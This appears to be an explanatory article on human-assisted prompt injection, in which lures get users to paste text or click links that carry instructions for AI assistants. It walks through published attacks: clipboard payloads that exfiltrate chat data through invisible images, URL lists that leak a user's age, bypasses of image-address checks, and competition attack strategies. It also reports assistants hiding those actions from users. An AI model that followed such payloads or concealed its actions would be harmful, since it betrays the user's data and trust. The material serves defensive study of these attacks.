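# Human-assisted prompt injection: how attackers get users to hand malicious content to AI assistants

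## How text supplied by a user can carry an attacker's instructions

In a prompt injection attack, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude reads text from a third party and follows it as an instruction, against its user's wishes. Usually the attacker plants the text where the assistant will fetch it, such as in a web page or an email. In human-assisted prompt injection, the attacker instead persuades the user to supply the text by pasting a passage, opening a link or uploading a file. The user means no harm and often doesn't know that the material contains instructions.

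The attack is therefore partly social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into doing something harmful. The lure is the message, page or button that persuades the user, and the payload is the part of the supplied content meant for the assistant.

### One stream of text

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. The company running the assistant normally gives the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user types anything. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the system prompt tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The user's message follows. If the question calls for it, the software around the model also fetches documents or web pages and adds them. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens,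 the word fragments in which it processes text.

Developers use tags to label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message or fetched content. The system prompt is meant to outrank the user, and the model should treat fetched content as information, never as instructions. Models follow this ranking only loosely. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. They then tested the classifiers on text whose style didn't match its tag. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when it was tagged as fetched content. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools) send private data to an attacker, the success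 rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Older technology had the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to the telephone network, which once carried control commands on the same channel as voices, so a caller could interfere with the system by whistling. A redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attack on databases, data entered on a web form runs as a command. Programmers can now prevent this by writing queries so that the database treats the entry only as data.

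David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Training and clever labeling can make such attacks less likely to work, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent them. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Vendors can and do fix particular products, but those fixes don't remove the underlying flaw.

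Pasting makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because text pasted into the message box is tagged as the user's own and has the user's authority. A payload on a web page has to sound like the user despite a tag that marks it as fetched. With pasted text, even a model that respected its tags perfectly would have to work out from the content that the user was showing it the text, not asking it to do what the text says.

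Often the text alone doesn't show whether an instruction in it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address below. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked only for a summary, an assistant that obeys it has followed an injected instruction. When a user pastes in text with a hurried question, or none, the model has to guess what the user wants.

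### Direct, indirect and human-assisted injection

In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the assistant's main user and types the instructions, for example to get around the provider's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party inserts the instructions by altering something the assistant will read, and the main user is often the person harmed. The doctored CV is an example of indirect injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives a lay definition that covers only attacks by a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. That definition is the relevant one for the cases below.

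In human-assisted injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, as in an indirect attack, but the payload can arrive in the user's own message, as in a direct one. Formal schemes don't always cover this combination. Chang and colleagues, who classify indirect injections along nine dimensions, exclude direct user instructions because those instructions define the task. That is reasonable for their purpose, since an assistant has to get its task from somewhere. But a defense that made the same distinction would treat a payload pasted by a deceived user as part of the task.

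The idea itself is nearly as old as the study of indirect injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and listed four ways of delivering one:

- Passive methods leave the payload in a place from which the assistant will retrieve it, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository.
- Active methods send it to the assistant, for instance in an email that a mail assistant or spam filter will process.
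- User-driven injections trick the users themselves into entering it.
- Hidden injections conceal it, for example in an image, in encoded text, or by having a small first instruction fetch a larger one from elsewhere.

The last item is a way to conceal an injection, and an attacker can combine it with any of the other three. The paper suggests that user-driven injection might be simpler than the rest and gives two examples. In the first, a recent exploit, a website inserts a payload into text that a visitor copies. The second needs no code. The attacker dares people to try a prompt written in a language they can't read, with a line such as "You won't believe ChatGPT's answer to this prompt!"

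The practice has no settled name, so anyone looking for cases has to search under several terms. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) still uses "user-driven injections", and gives the example of instructors who hide odd instructions in white text in an assignment to catch students who give the whole thing to an AI. Roman Samoilenko, the software engineer behind the copied-text exploit, called it "copied prompt injection" in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, but said the name was open to discussion. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) uses a narrower term, "Unwitting User Context-Data Injection", for cases where the user puts the payload into a document, a note or a customer record that an assistant reads later. CrowdStrike distinguishes this from tricking someone into submitting a malicious prompt directly. *Triggered*, an entry in MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems,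 covers injections that a user's action or some other event sets off, whoever put the payload there.

### What the user has to do

A more useful way to sort the attacks is by how much the attacker needs from the victim.

1. Nothing. The assistant processes incoming material by itself, like the mail assistant in Greshake and colleagues' active methods.
2. Ask for a summary, or make some other ordinary request. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put a payload in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. It took effect when the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings.
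3. Click. A link can contain a pre-filled prompt, text that the link places in the assistant's input box. Microsoft (2026) describes malicious links whose prompt the assistant processes immediately, so the click is all the attacker needs.
4. Click and send. The link fills the box, but nothing happens until the user presses Enter.
5. Paste. The user copies text from somewhere and puts it into the conversation, as the students do with their assignment.
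6. Approve. The assistant asks before it acts, and the user agrees. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase, and advises users to check the details first.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the attacker doesn't need to get the victim to do anything. The first two levels qualify, since people who ask about their meetings do so for their own reasons. Human-assisted injection generally starts at the third level, but it can start at the second if a lure prompted the request, as when a web page urges visitors to have an assistant summarize it.

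The levels are ordered by how much effort they require from the victim, not by how dangerous they are. Each extra action gives the victim another chance to lose interest or become suspicious. But the extra actions can also help the attacker, because pasted text gains the standing of the user's own words, and an approval can unlock actions that the assistant would never take unasked. The level also depends on how the company built the product. The same lure may need one click in one product, and a click and a press of Enter in another. Approval differs slightly from the other five levels because it can be combined with any of them.

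### Source, sink and the four steps

An attacker who gets a payload in front of a model still needs a way to do damage with it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes these two requirements with terms from conventional security engineering, "source" and "sink". A source is a way to influence the assistant. A sink is a capability that becomes harmful once the assistant is under that influence, such as sending information to a third party or following a link.

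A customer-service desk, which OpenAI uses as a comparison in the same post, has both a source and a sink. The source is the messages from customers, some of whom falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and the sink is the employee's power to pay refunds. A sensible company trains its staff to spot liars, but it also limits how much any one employee can pay out in case the training fails. OpenAI applies the same thinking to ChatGPT, where a safeguard called Safe Url backs up the model's own refusals. In a human-assisted attack, a trusted colleague brings the dishonest customer's letter to the desk, so the customer never has to contact it.

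From the lure to the harm, such an attack goes through four steps. The user supplies the content, the model follows the payload, a harmful capability is within reach, and the user gives any confirmation that the product asks for. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(success) = P(supply) × P(follow | supply) × P(reach | supply, follow) × P(confirm | supply, follow, reach)

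The first factor is the chance that a person who sees the lure does what it asks. This depends on the lure, on how much the person trusts the place where it appears, and on whether anything looks wrong before they submit the text. The factor also includes confirmation steps, which are points where nothing further happens until the user acts. For example, the model doesn't read a pre-filled prompt until the user presses Enter.

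The second is the chance that the model acts on the payload after receiving it. This depends on the payload's wording, the model's training, and the request that came with the text.

The third factor is whether the misled assistant can do the harm the attacker wants. This depends mostly on the product and its settings, such as whether the assistant can read the user's mail, contact outside addresses or store facts for later conversations. Removing every tool doesn't quite bring this factor to zero, because the assistant can still show the user a false answer or a link to a fraudulent site, which is enough for some attackers.

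The fourth is the chance that the user approves when the assistant asks. Where the product doesn't ask, it equals one.

The formula holds even if the steps are dependent, and they probably are. People who have just pasted a stranger's text without reading it may well be more likely than other users to also approve the next request without reading it. An approval rate measured on users who hadn't been lured could therefore be too low for this group.

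Published attack success rates usually leave out the first factor. They measure the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal under stated test conditions. OpenAI reports that one malicious email, which outside researchers reported to it in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing. In that test, the email was already in the inbox and the user made one particular, very broad request. The 50% figure does not measure how often real users would create those conditions, and human-assisted attacks depend heavily on that.

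Because the factors multiply, a defender who reduces any one of them to zero stops the attack. David C trusts fixed limits on what the system can do, which reduce the third factor, more than attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is easy to apply to an email from a stranger but harder to apply to pasted text, because the system identifies only the user as the source and leaves the privileges unchanged.

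## Text copied from a web page with instructions added

Samoilenko tested his copied-text attack in the spring of 2023 on the web version of ChatGPT. He says it exploited no software vulnerability and only combined a set of tricks.

### From the copied passage to the invisible image

The attack begins when a visitor to the attacker's website copies some text. Browsers let a page's code change what goes onto the clipboard, and Samoilenko's page used this to add a payload to the copied text. Nothing on the screen shows the visitor that the clipboard holds more than the harmless passage they selected.

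Next, the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT. The payload is now visible in the message box in ordinary English, so anyone who reads the whole message before pressing Enter will find it. Samoilenko thought very few people look carefully at what they paste. ChatGPT didn't ask the user to approve anything after they pressed Enter.

At the time, ChatGPT could show a picture from any website if its answer included the picture's address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The payload contained instructions to add such a picture and write part of the conversation into its address. To load the picture, the victim's browser sent the full address to the attacker's server, which recorded it and returned a single transparent pixel. The victim therefore saw a normal answer and no picture. Samoilenko noted that the victim might realize something was wrong if ChatGPT was under heavy load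 and wrote a long response slowly.

A payload could also tell ChatGPT to add the image to every later answer without commenting on it. Samoilenko tried this, then asked about the tallest building in the world and the first US president, and both questions reached his server. A victim would have had nothing new to inspect, because the only readable trace of the attack was in a message they had already sent.

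In another test, Samoilenko asked ChatGPT to fix a short login function, and ChatGPT leaked the corrected code, including the username and password written in it, through the image's address. But he found it very difficult to make ChatGPT send passwords or access keys when the payload asked for them. The password in the login function leaked because it was part of a piece of code, which ChatGPT sent much more readily.

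The attack was unreliable. ChatGPT's answers vary, so a payload that worked once could fail the next time. The result also depended on the earlier conversation, how the user phrased later requests and the payload's position in the passage. Samoilenko gave no success rate.

### What OpenAI's fix removed

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, discovered the image flaw independently that same spring. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, OpenAI first responded that this was a feature and that it didn't plan to address it. Other companies treated it as a bug. Rehberger reported the same problem in Microsoft's Bing Chat on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft fixed it on June 15, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. His *Trust No AI* (2024) lists eleven products in which he found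 and reported the flaw, including Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December 2023, as Willison (2023) noted in an update to his April post about Samoilenko's attack. Rehberger examined the change the day he noticed it. His Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, describes a check that runs before ChatGPT's web app displays an image. The app sends the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classifies it as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the browser never requests the image, so the data in the address does not reach the attacker.

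The fix therefore restricted how data could leave but did not prevent the injection. A pasted payload still reached the model, which could still follow it and write out the image's address. Another of Samoilenko's examples, a payload that only told ChatGPT to add a link to a fraudulent site, did not need an image.

OpenAI's check on image addresses still let some data out. Rehberger set up 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed the check. He sent the word "hi" to his server as two separate requests. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet. Willison called the solution "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside websites, as Samoilenko had more or less recommended in April.

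Researchers kept finding ways around the check for almost two years. Rehberger reported several to OpenAI in October 2024. By the time he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red, an attacker could access past conversations as well as the current one. The security company Tenable (2025) published another bypass that OpenAI had not yet fixed. Around August 2025, OpenAI strengthened the check, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had shown publicly.

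### An age bracket from a page of code

By 2024 ChatGPT could also open web pages for its users, which gave attackers a second way to send data out. OpenAI had anticipated this and let ChatGPT open only addresses that appeared in the prompt, so an attacker couldn't use a payload to make it add the user's age to the end of a link and then open the result.

Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, got around the rule by supplying every possible address in advance. His payload contained six web addresses, one for each age bracket from under 10 to 50–60, with an instruction to open the one that matched the user. All six were in the prompt, so the rule allowed any of them. The attacker learned the user's age bracket by seeing which address ChatGPT opened. One visit to an address chosen from a list of *k* can convey at most log₂ *k* bits,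 or about 2.6 bits for six brackets.

Schwartzman placed the payload inside a large block of code from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The lure was a line such as "You won't believe what ChatGPT outputs when fed with code!" When the victim pasted the code, ChatGPT inferred the victim's age bracket from the conversation and from its memory, which keeps facts about the user between chats. It then opened the web address matching that bracket and replied only "Yawn, I can write this in my sleep..."

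The user didn't need to have stated their age, because a remark about graduating from high school that day would be enough. If ChatGPT had no relevant information, Schwartzman suggested using two pastes some weeks apart. The first would include an instruction to remember any hints the user gave about their age, and the second would collect that information.

The victim could have found the payload by reading the code. After pressing Enter, they saw the joke and a small box above it showing that ChatGPT had opened a web address. Clicking the box showed which address, but by then the attacker had the information. ChatGPT never asked for approval.

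Schwartzman's first version stole only an age bracket, and he designed a second that sent a postal code one digit at a time. It was slower, which gave the user more time to notice and stop it. It also needed a short program, because ChatGPT made mistakes when it had to work out on its own which web addresses to open. ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt, so the method could send at most ten characters.

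Both versions are proofs of concept. Schwartzman published code and a video of each but no success rate. The demonstrations show that ChatGPT could leak the information once someone had pasted the text, but not how many people would have pasted it, because he didn't test the lure on anyone.

Nobody accepted the report as a vulnerability. OpenAI's bug-reporting program marked it "non applicable". MITRE, which catalogs software flaws, called the report very interesting but said it couldn't issue an identifier for a web application. Japan's IT promotion agency, IPA, said it could do nothing because OpenAI's terms of use make users solely responsible for what they put into ChatGPT and what comes out. That reasoning suits users who know what they are typing much better than users who have been deceived. The year before, Samoilenko had agreed that users should check what they paste, but thought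 they were so easy to trick that the attack needed a proper fix anyway.

### Why someone would paste it

Samoilenko's attack requires almost no persuasion because the visitor already has a reason to copy the passage, such as wanting a summary. The page adds the payload to the copied text. ChatGPT also does the task the visitor requested, so the result gives the visitor no reason to check the pasted text.

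Schwartzman's lure makes people curious enough to paste the code. The code's length helps hide the payload, since few people will read a large block of somebody else's code before trying what looks like a joke. Victims were promised a surprising answer, so the odd canned reply seems to be the whole point of the trick.

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an optimization program to generate payloads that look like gibberish, with fragments of several languages and stray symbols, so careful reading is less help against them. In the paper's scenario, a job applicant named Alice searches a prompt marketplace for something to improve her cover letter. She pastes the prompt and her letter into LeChat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, and gets what looks like an empty reply. She assumes the prompt doesn't work and tries another. But the reply contains an invisible image,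 whose web address carries her name, phone number, email address, job, city and ZIP code to the attacker.

In tests on LeChat, the payload produced a working image address every time, and about 80% of the information it extracted was correct. Mistral has since fixed the flaw by restricting images in LeChat (Willison, 2024).

Samoilenko advised people to glance over what they have copied, and a glance at Alice's prompt would at least show that it was strange. But an attacker can give people a reason to expect a strange prompt. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point suggest that an attacker could advertise a malicious prompt as a way to unlock ChatGPT's paid features for free. People who expect a hack will expect it to contain long, opaque passages. The researchers also mention the lists of "top prompts for productivity"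 that circulate on blogs and social media. Many users routinely copy from these lists and don't imagine that a prompt could make the assistant send their conversation to someone else.

### The comparison with older paste scams

Schwartzman compares pasting an unfamiliar prompt to running an unfamiliar file. He argues that most people know to think before running a file and should learn to do the same with prompts, because a prompt can change how ChatGPT behaves and let an attacker take the personal data in its memory.

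Scams that persuade people to paste code into a browser's developer console or a computer's command window are an even closer match. The attacker has no access to the victim's accounts or computer, so they get the victim to run the code for them. People who can't read code can't tell what it will do by looking at it.

Pasted code is more reliable for the attacker because a computer runs it exactly as written. A language model may ignore a payload or get it wrong, as both Samoilenko and Schwartzman found. Code in a command window can also do anything the user's computer account allows, while a payload is limited to what the assistant can reach. That difference shrinks as people connect their email and files to assistants.

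Asking someone to paste text into a chatbot helps the attacker because the request looks ordinary, since chatbots are made for this. A stranger's request to open a command window ought to seem odd, because most people never open one. A warning at every paste into a chatbot would interrupt a great deal of harmless use.

Schwartzman proposed two narrower safeguards as temporary measures. ChatGPT could ask for confirmation before opening any link, or refuse to open links when the prompt contained pasted text. The second would have stopped his attack, but it would also stop users from pasting in a link and asking for a summary of the page. Asking every time also has a drawback, since frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

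### Whether these attacks still work in 2026

Samoilenko's original version should now fail in ChatGPT. Under the rules that OpenAI described in January 2026, ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, it looks for a different site or warns the user. The attack writes text from the user's chat into a new address, which the crawler won't have found.

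Schwartzman's version is harder to rule out. Rehberger writes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (Embrace The Red) that, as far as he understands, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's message as safe for that chat. If so, a list of addresses that the victim pasted in would pass the check, as it passed the simpler rule in 2024. Rehberger adds that an attacker could spell out data using pages the crawler has already recorded, one for each letter.

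Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude, which may open addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Until recently, Claude could also follow links on the pages it had opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following links that spelled them out letter by letter. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow such links, but Claude can still open addresses in the user's message.

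Check Point showed twice in 2026 that pasted prompts could still make ChatGPT leak data, each time by a new route. In the case it published in March, the data left through the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code, which had no ordinary internet connection but could still look up website names. The researchers hid data in the names it looked up. After a single paste, ChatGPT could send the attacker a summary of each later message without warning the user or asking for approval. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

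The other case, from September, also put data outside the conversation at risk. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), an attacker could deliver the payload through a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also fetched hidden commands from an internal OpenAI service that other users' sessions could write to. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's ChatGPT account through the same service. OpenAI has since shut down the part of the service that made this possible.

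Results for ChatGPT were more encouraging in tests where it fetched the malicious web page itself. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) made 48 valid attempts to get the ChatGPT product to leak a secret this way, and all of them failed. The same kind of attack worked up to 100% of the time on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, when they used it without the rest of the product. These tests don't show how ChatGPT would treat the same instructions in a message from its user.

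## How models treat instructions inside pasted text

Developers train models to do what the user asks, so malicious instructions in the user's own message are hard for a model to reject. Most defenses look for instructions in web pages, emails and other content that the assistant fetches with its tools, none of which should count as a command. A filter that scans only tool results misses anything the user pastes into the message box.

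### The published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for model behavior that cover instructions in shared material. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority, no matter who sent the message. The model should treat any instructions inside them as information rather than follow them, unless the user asks it to do so outside the quotation. Text counts as quoted if it is in quotation marks or in a structured format such as JSON or XML.

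Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on formatting. It distinguishes the people and companies whose instructions Claude should give weight to from material such as search results and documents, including those a user shares. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to help.

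Under either rule, an article with a payload at the end should be harmless to paste, but the model first has to recognize which text is the article. People rarely put quotation marks around what they paste, so the cue that the Model Spec relies on is usually missing. Claude has to work out where the shared document ends and the user's request begins, and a payload at the end of a copied passage appears where many users type their question.

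Neither rule helps much when the lure is itself a prompt. The job applicant in Fu and colleagues' scenario pasted in a prompt from a marketplace because she wanted the assistant to follow it, though she didn't understand it. Treating the prompt only as information would have failed her, as it would anyone who uses prompt templates. The text's origin doesn't show which of its instructions she wanted followed, so the model would have to evaluate the actions themselves and recognize that she could not have wanted her contact details sent to an unknown address.

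### Success rates in OpenAI's tests

On August 3, OpenAI added tests of direct and indirect prompt injection to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The direct attacks are meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the system message, and the indirect ones arrive through a third-party tool. In both, the attacker controls a single message.

That attacker is itself a model, called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company trained it and a group of defending models against each other at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

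The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first row's direct and indirect rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6 Sol figures from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The two GPT-6 sources report the share of direct and indirect attacks that the model resisted, so the rates in the table are 100% minus the reported figures.

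| Model | Direct | Indirect | Gray Swan test, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |

The last column comes from a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The column shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were on during the test.

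Astra's indirect failure rate is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a large improvement in two months. But both rates are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. An attacker who plans to trick users can try payloads on their own account and publish only one that works.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat credits Anthropic with publishing success rates for four kinds of agent. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without extra safeguards, had a success rate of about 18% after one attempt and nearly 80% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance, the rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts. The slower rise suggests that in some scenarios the model resisted the attack however often it was repeated.

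None of these figures covers the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the 6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help, and adjusted them before release. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injection, but this decline is a reason not to assume that each release is safer than the last.

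### The missing test

Neither of OpenAI's tests covers an innocent user who pastes in hostile text, so the 0.05% figure doesn't estimate how often pasted attacks succeed. In the direct test, the user is the attacker, and the attack conflicts with the system message. A deceived user often pastes in an instruction that users are allowed to give, such as to open a link, so it doesn't conflict with the system message even though this user doesn't want it followed. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the direct test and still follow the pasted instruction.

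The indirect test has the same victim as a paste attack, but it labels the hostile text as coming from a tool, not from the user. This is a reason to expect the same payload to succeed more often when someone pastes it, though how much more often is unknown. Some scenarios used to train GPT-Red put the payload in a local file, which is closer to an uploaded document than to pasted text.

The closest thing to the missing test is a study of grading, covered in gentic.news' *Frontier AI Models Resist Prompt Injection Attacks in Grading, New Study Finds*, in which models graded texts that contained hidden instructions. The instructions did not significantly bias the frontier models, though smaller and older models were more vulnerable. This is good news for teachers and recruiters who give other people's documents to an assistant. However, a rubric and a well-defined task make a stray instruction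 easy to recognize as out of place, and the model has neither when a user pastes in a page of code to see what happens.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, most of them from 2025. They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

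Across the 41 scenarios, the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark another email, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and another AI model judged the answer. Concealment matters because many users read only the final answer.

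Conditions otherwise favored the attackers, who saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked companies to turn off their extra filters. But attackers had only one message and couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within the conversation. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

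The researchers used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four strategies per attempt. These are some of them:

| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning that imitates the model's own | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Promises of reward or threats of punishment | 4.0% | 6,575 |
| Fake messages from the user and assistant | 3.7% | 56,909 |
| Plain commands to override the rules | 3.4% | 50,086 |
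| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% | 111,270 |
| Claims of urgency | 3.3% | 64,244 |
| Emotional appeals | 1.6% | 1,152 |

The tricks that worked best on models were different from those that work best on people. The most successful strategy was to write text that looks like the model's own thoughts, which would make no sense as a way to deceive a person. Plain commands did exactly as well as impersonation, and emotional appeals did about half as well as either.

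The differences are too small and messy to support a firm ranking, though. Most attempts combined several strategies, so one attempt could count as both a command and an impersonation. Participants chose their own targets, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. Emotional appeals produced only about 18 successes, so a few skilled participants who favored them could have changed the result.

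A strategy's success also depends heavily on who carries it out. Fake reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time in the competition, but when an early version of GPT-Red used it in direct attacks on GPT-5.1, it succeeded more than 95% of the time, according to OpenAI. Training reduced this to below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a copy of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A low success rate for human attackers therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for a good automated attacker.

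The competition's most worrying results for human-assisted attacks show that successful attacks can be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same GPT and Claude models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker with such a payload doesn't need to know which assistant the victim uses, and their success rate would be far above the competition's average of 3.2%.

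### The argument that some injections will always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better training can't completely solve the problem. They begin with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on five things: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

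The paper extends this to an assistant's actions. An attacker can lie about any of the five, and the action would be appropriate if the lie were true. For example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An assistant fails at its job if it ignores a real approval, but falls for an attack if it believes an invented one. The email contains the same words either way, so an assistant that separates instructions from data still can't tell whether the approval is real.

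The formal version is short. Let *o* be everything the assistant can observe when it decides, including anything it has verified. Suppose that two situations produce the same *o*, but an action is appropriate in the first and an attacker has set up the second. The assistant can't distinguish them, so it takes the action with the same probability *p* in both. It is wrong in the attack if it acts, and wrong in the legitimate case if it refuses. The two error rates add up to one:

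*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

So at least one of them must be 50% or more. An assistant that always acts or always refuses gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The arithmetic is correct, so the question is how often such pairs of situations occur. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prove they exist in every product, and uses experiments to argue that they will be common.

In the main experiment, an AI attacker wrote emails designed to get an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email, though the user had asked only for something like a summary. Ordinary false claims of authorization worked in 0.67% of cases. When the attacker could revise its email after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The assistant then treated the invented permission as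 if the user had given it. The same emails, without further revision, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

This is strong evidence that a model can't reliably judge who wrote a text from the text itself, but weaker evidence that such attacks are unavoidable. The attacker had up to 45 tries per scenario, with feedback from a judge after each one. The system prompt also instructed the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out the most obvious way to discover that the permission was false. The test counted any email sent, even a routine acknowledgment that might do little harm.

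Pasted text makes this problem worse because the attacker doesn't need to forge a message from the user. The user delivers the payload in a real one. But the user is also present, so the assistant can ask them what they intended. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that further checks, including asking the user, can resolve the ambiguity. The theorem no longer applies once the assistant has an answer that differs between the two situations. Even a user who has misunderstood the pasted text usually knows whether they meant to send their address to a stranger, though they may agree without reading the question.

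The best reply to the impossibility argument is that a product can be safe without a model that is always right. The two kinds of error don't cost the same. Suppose that a share *q* of these ambiguous cases are attacks, that acting in an attack costs *H*, and that refusing a legitimate request costs *R*. The expected cost per case is

*q* · *p* · *H* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*) · *R*

which is lowest at *p* = 0 whenever *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*R*. If one in a thousand such cases is an attack, the assistant should still refuse when the harm is more than 999 times as bad as the inconvenience. Leaking somebody's whole mailbox could easily be that bad, compared with making them repeat a request. For a harmless action such as translating a paragraph, the assistant should just go ahead.

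For a similar reason, OpenAI limits what a misled assistant can do. Its post on designing agents compares spotting a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. These limits don't refute the theorem. Some legitimate requests will still fail or need an extra click, and companies that want agents to work unattended for hours will be tempted to remove those clicks. But under the theorem, companies can still choose which error to make, and "always fall for" in the paper's title overstates what the paper proves.

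### How much the user's own words matter

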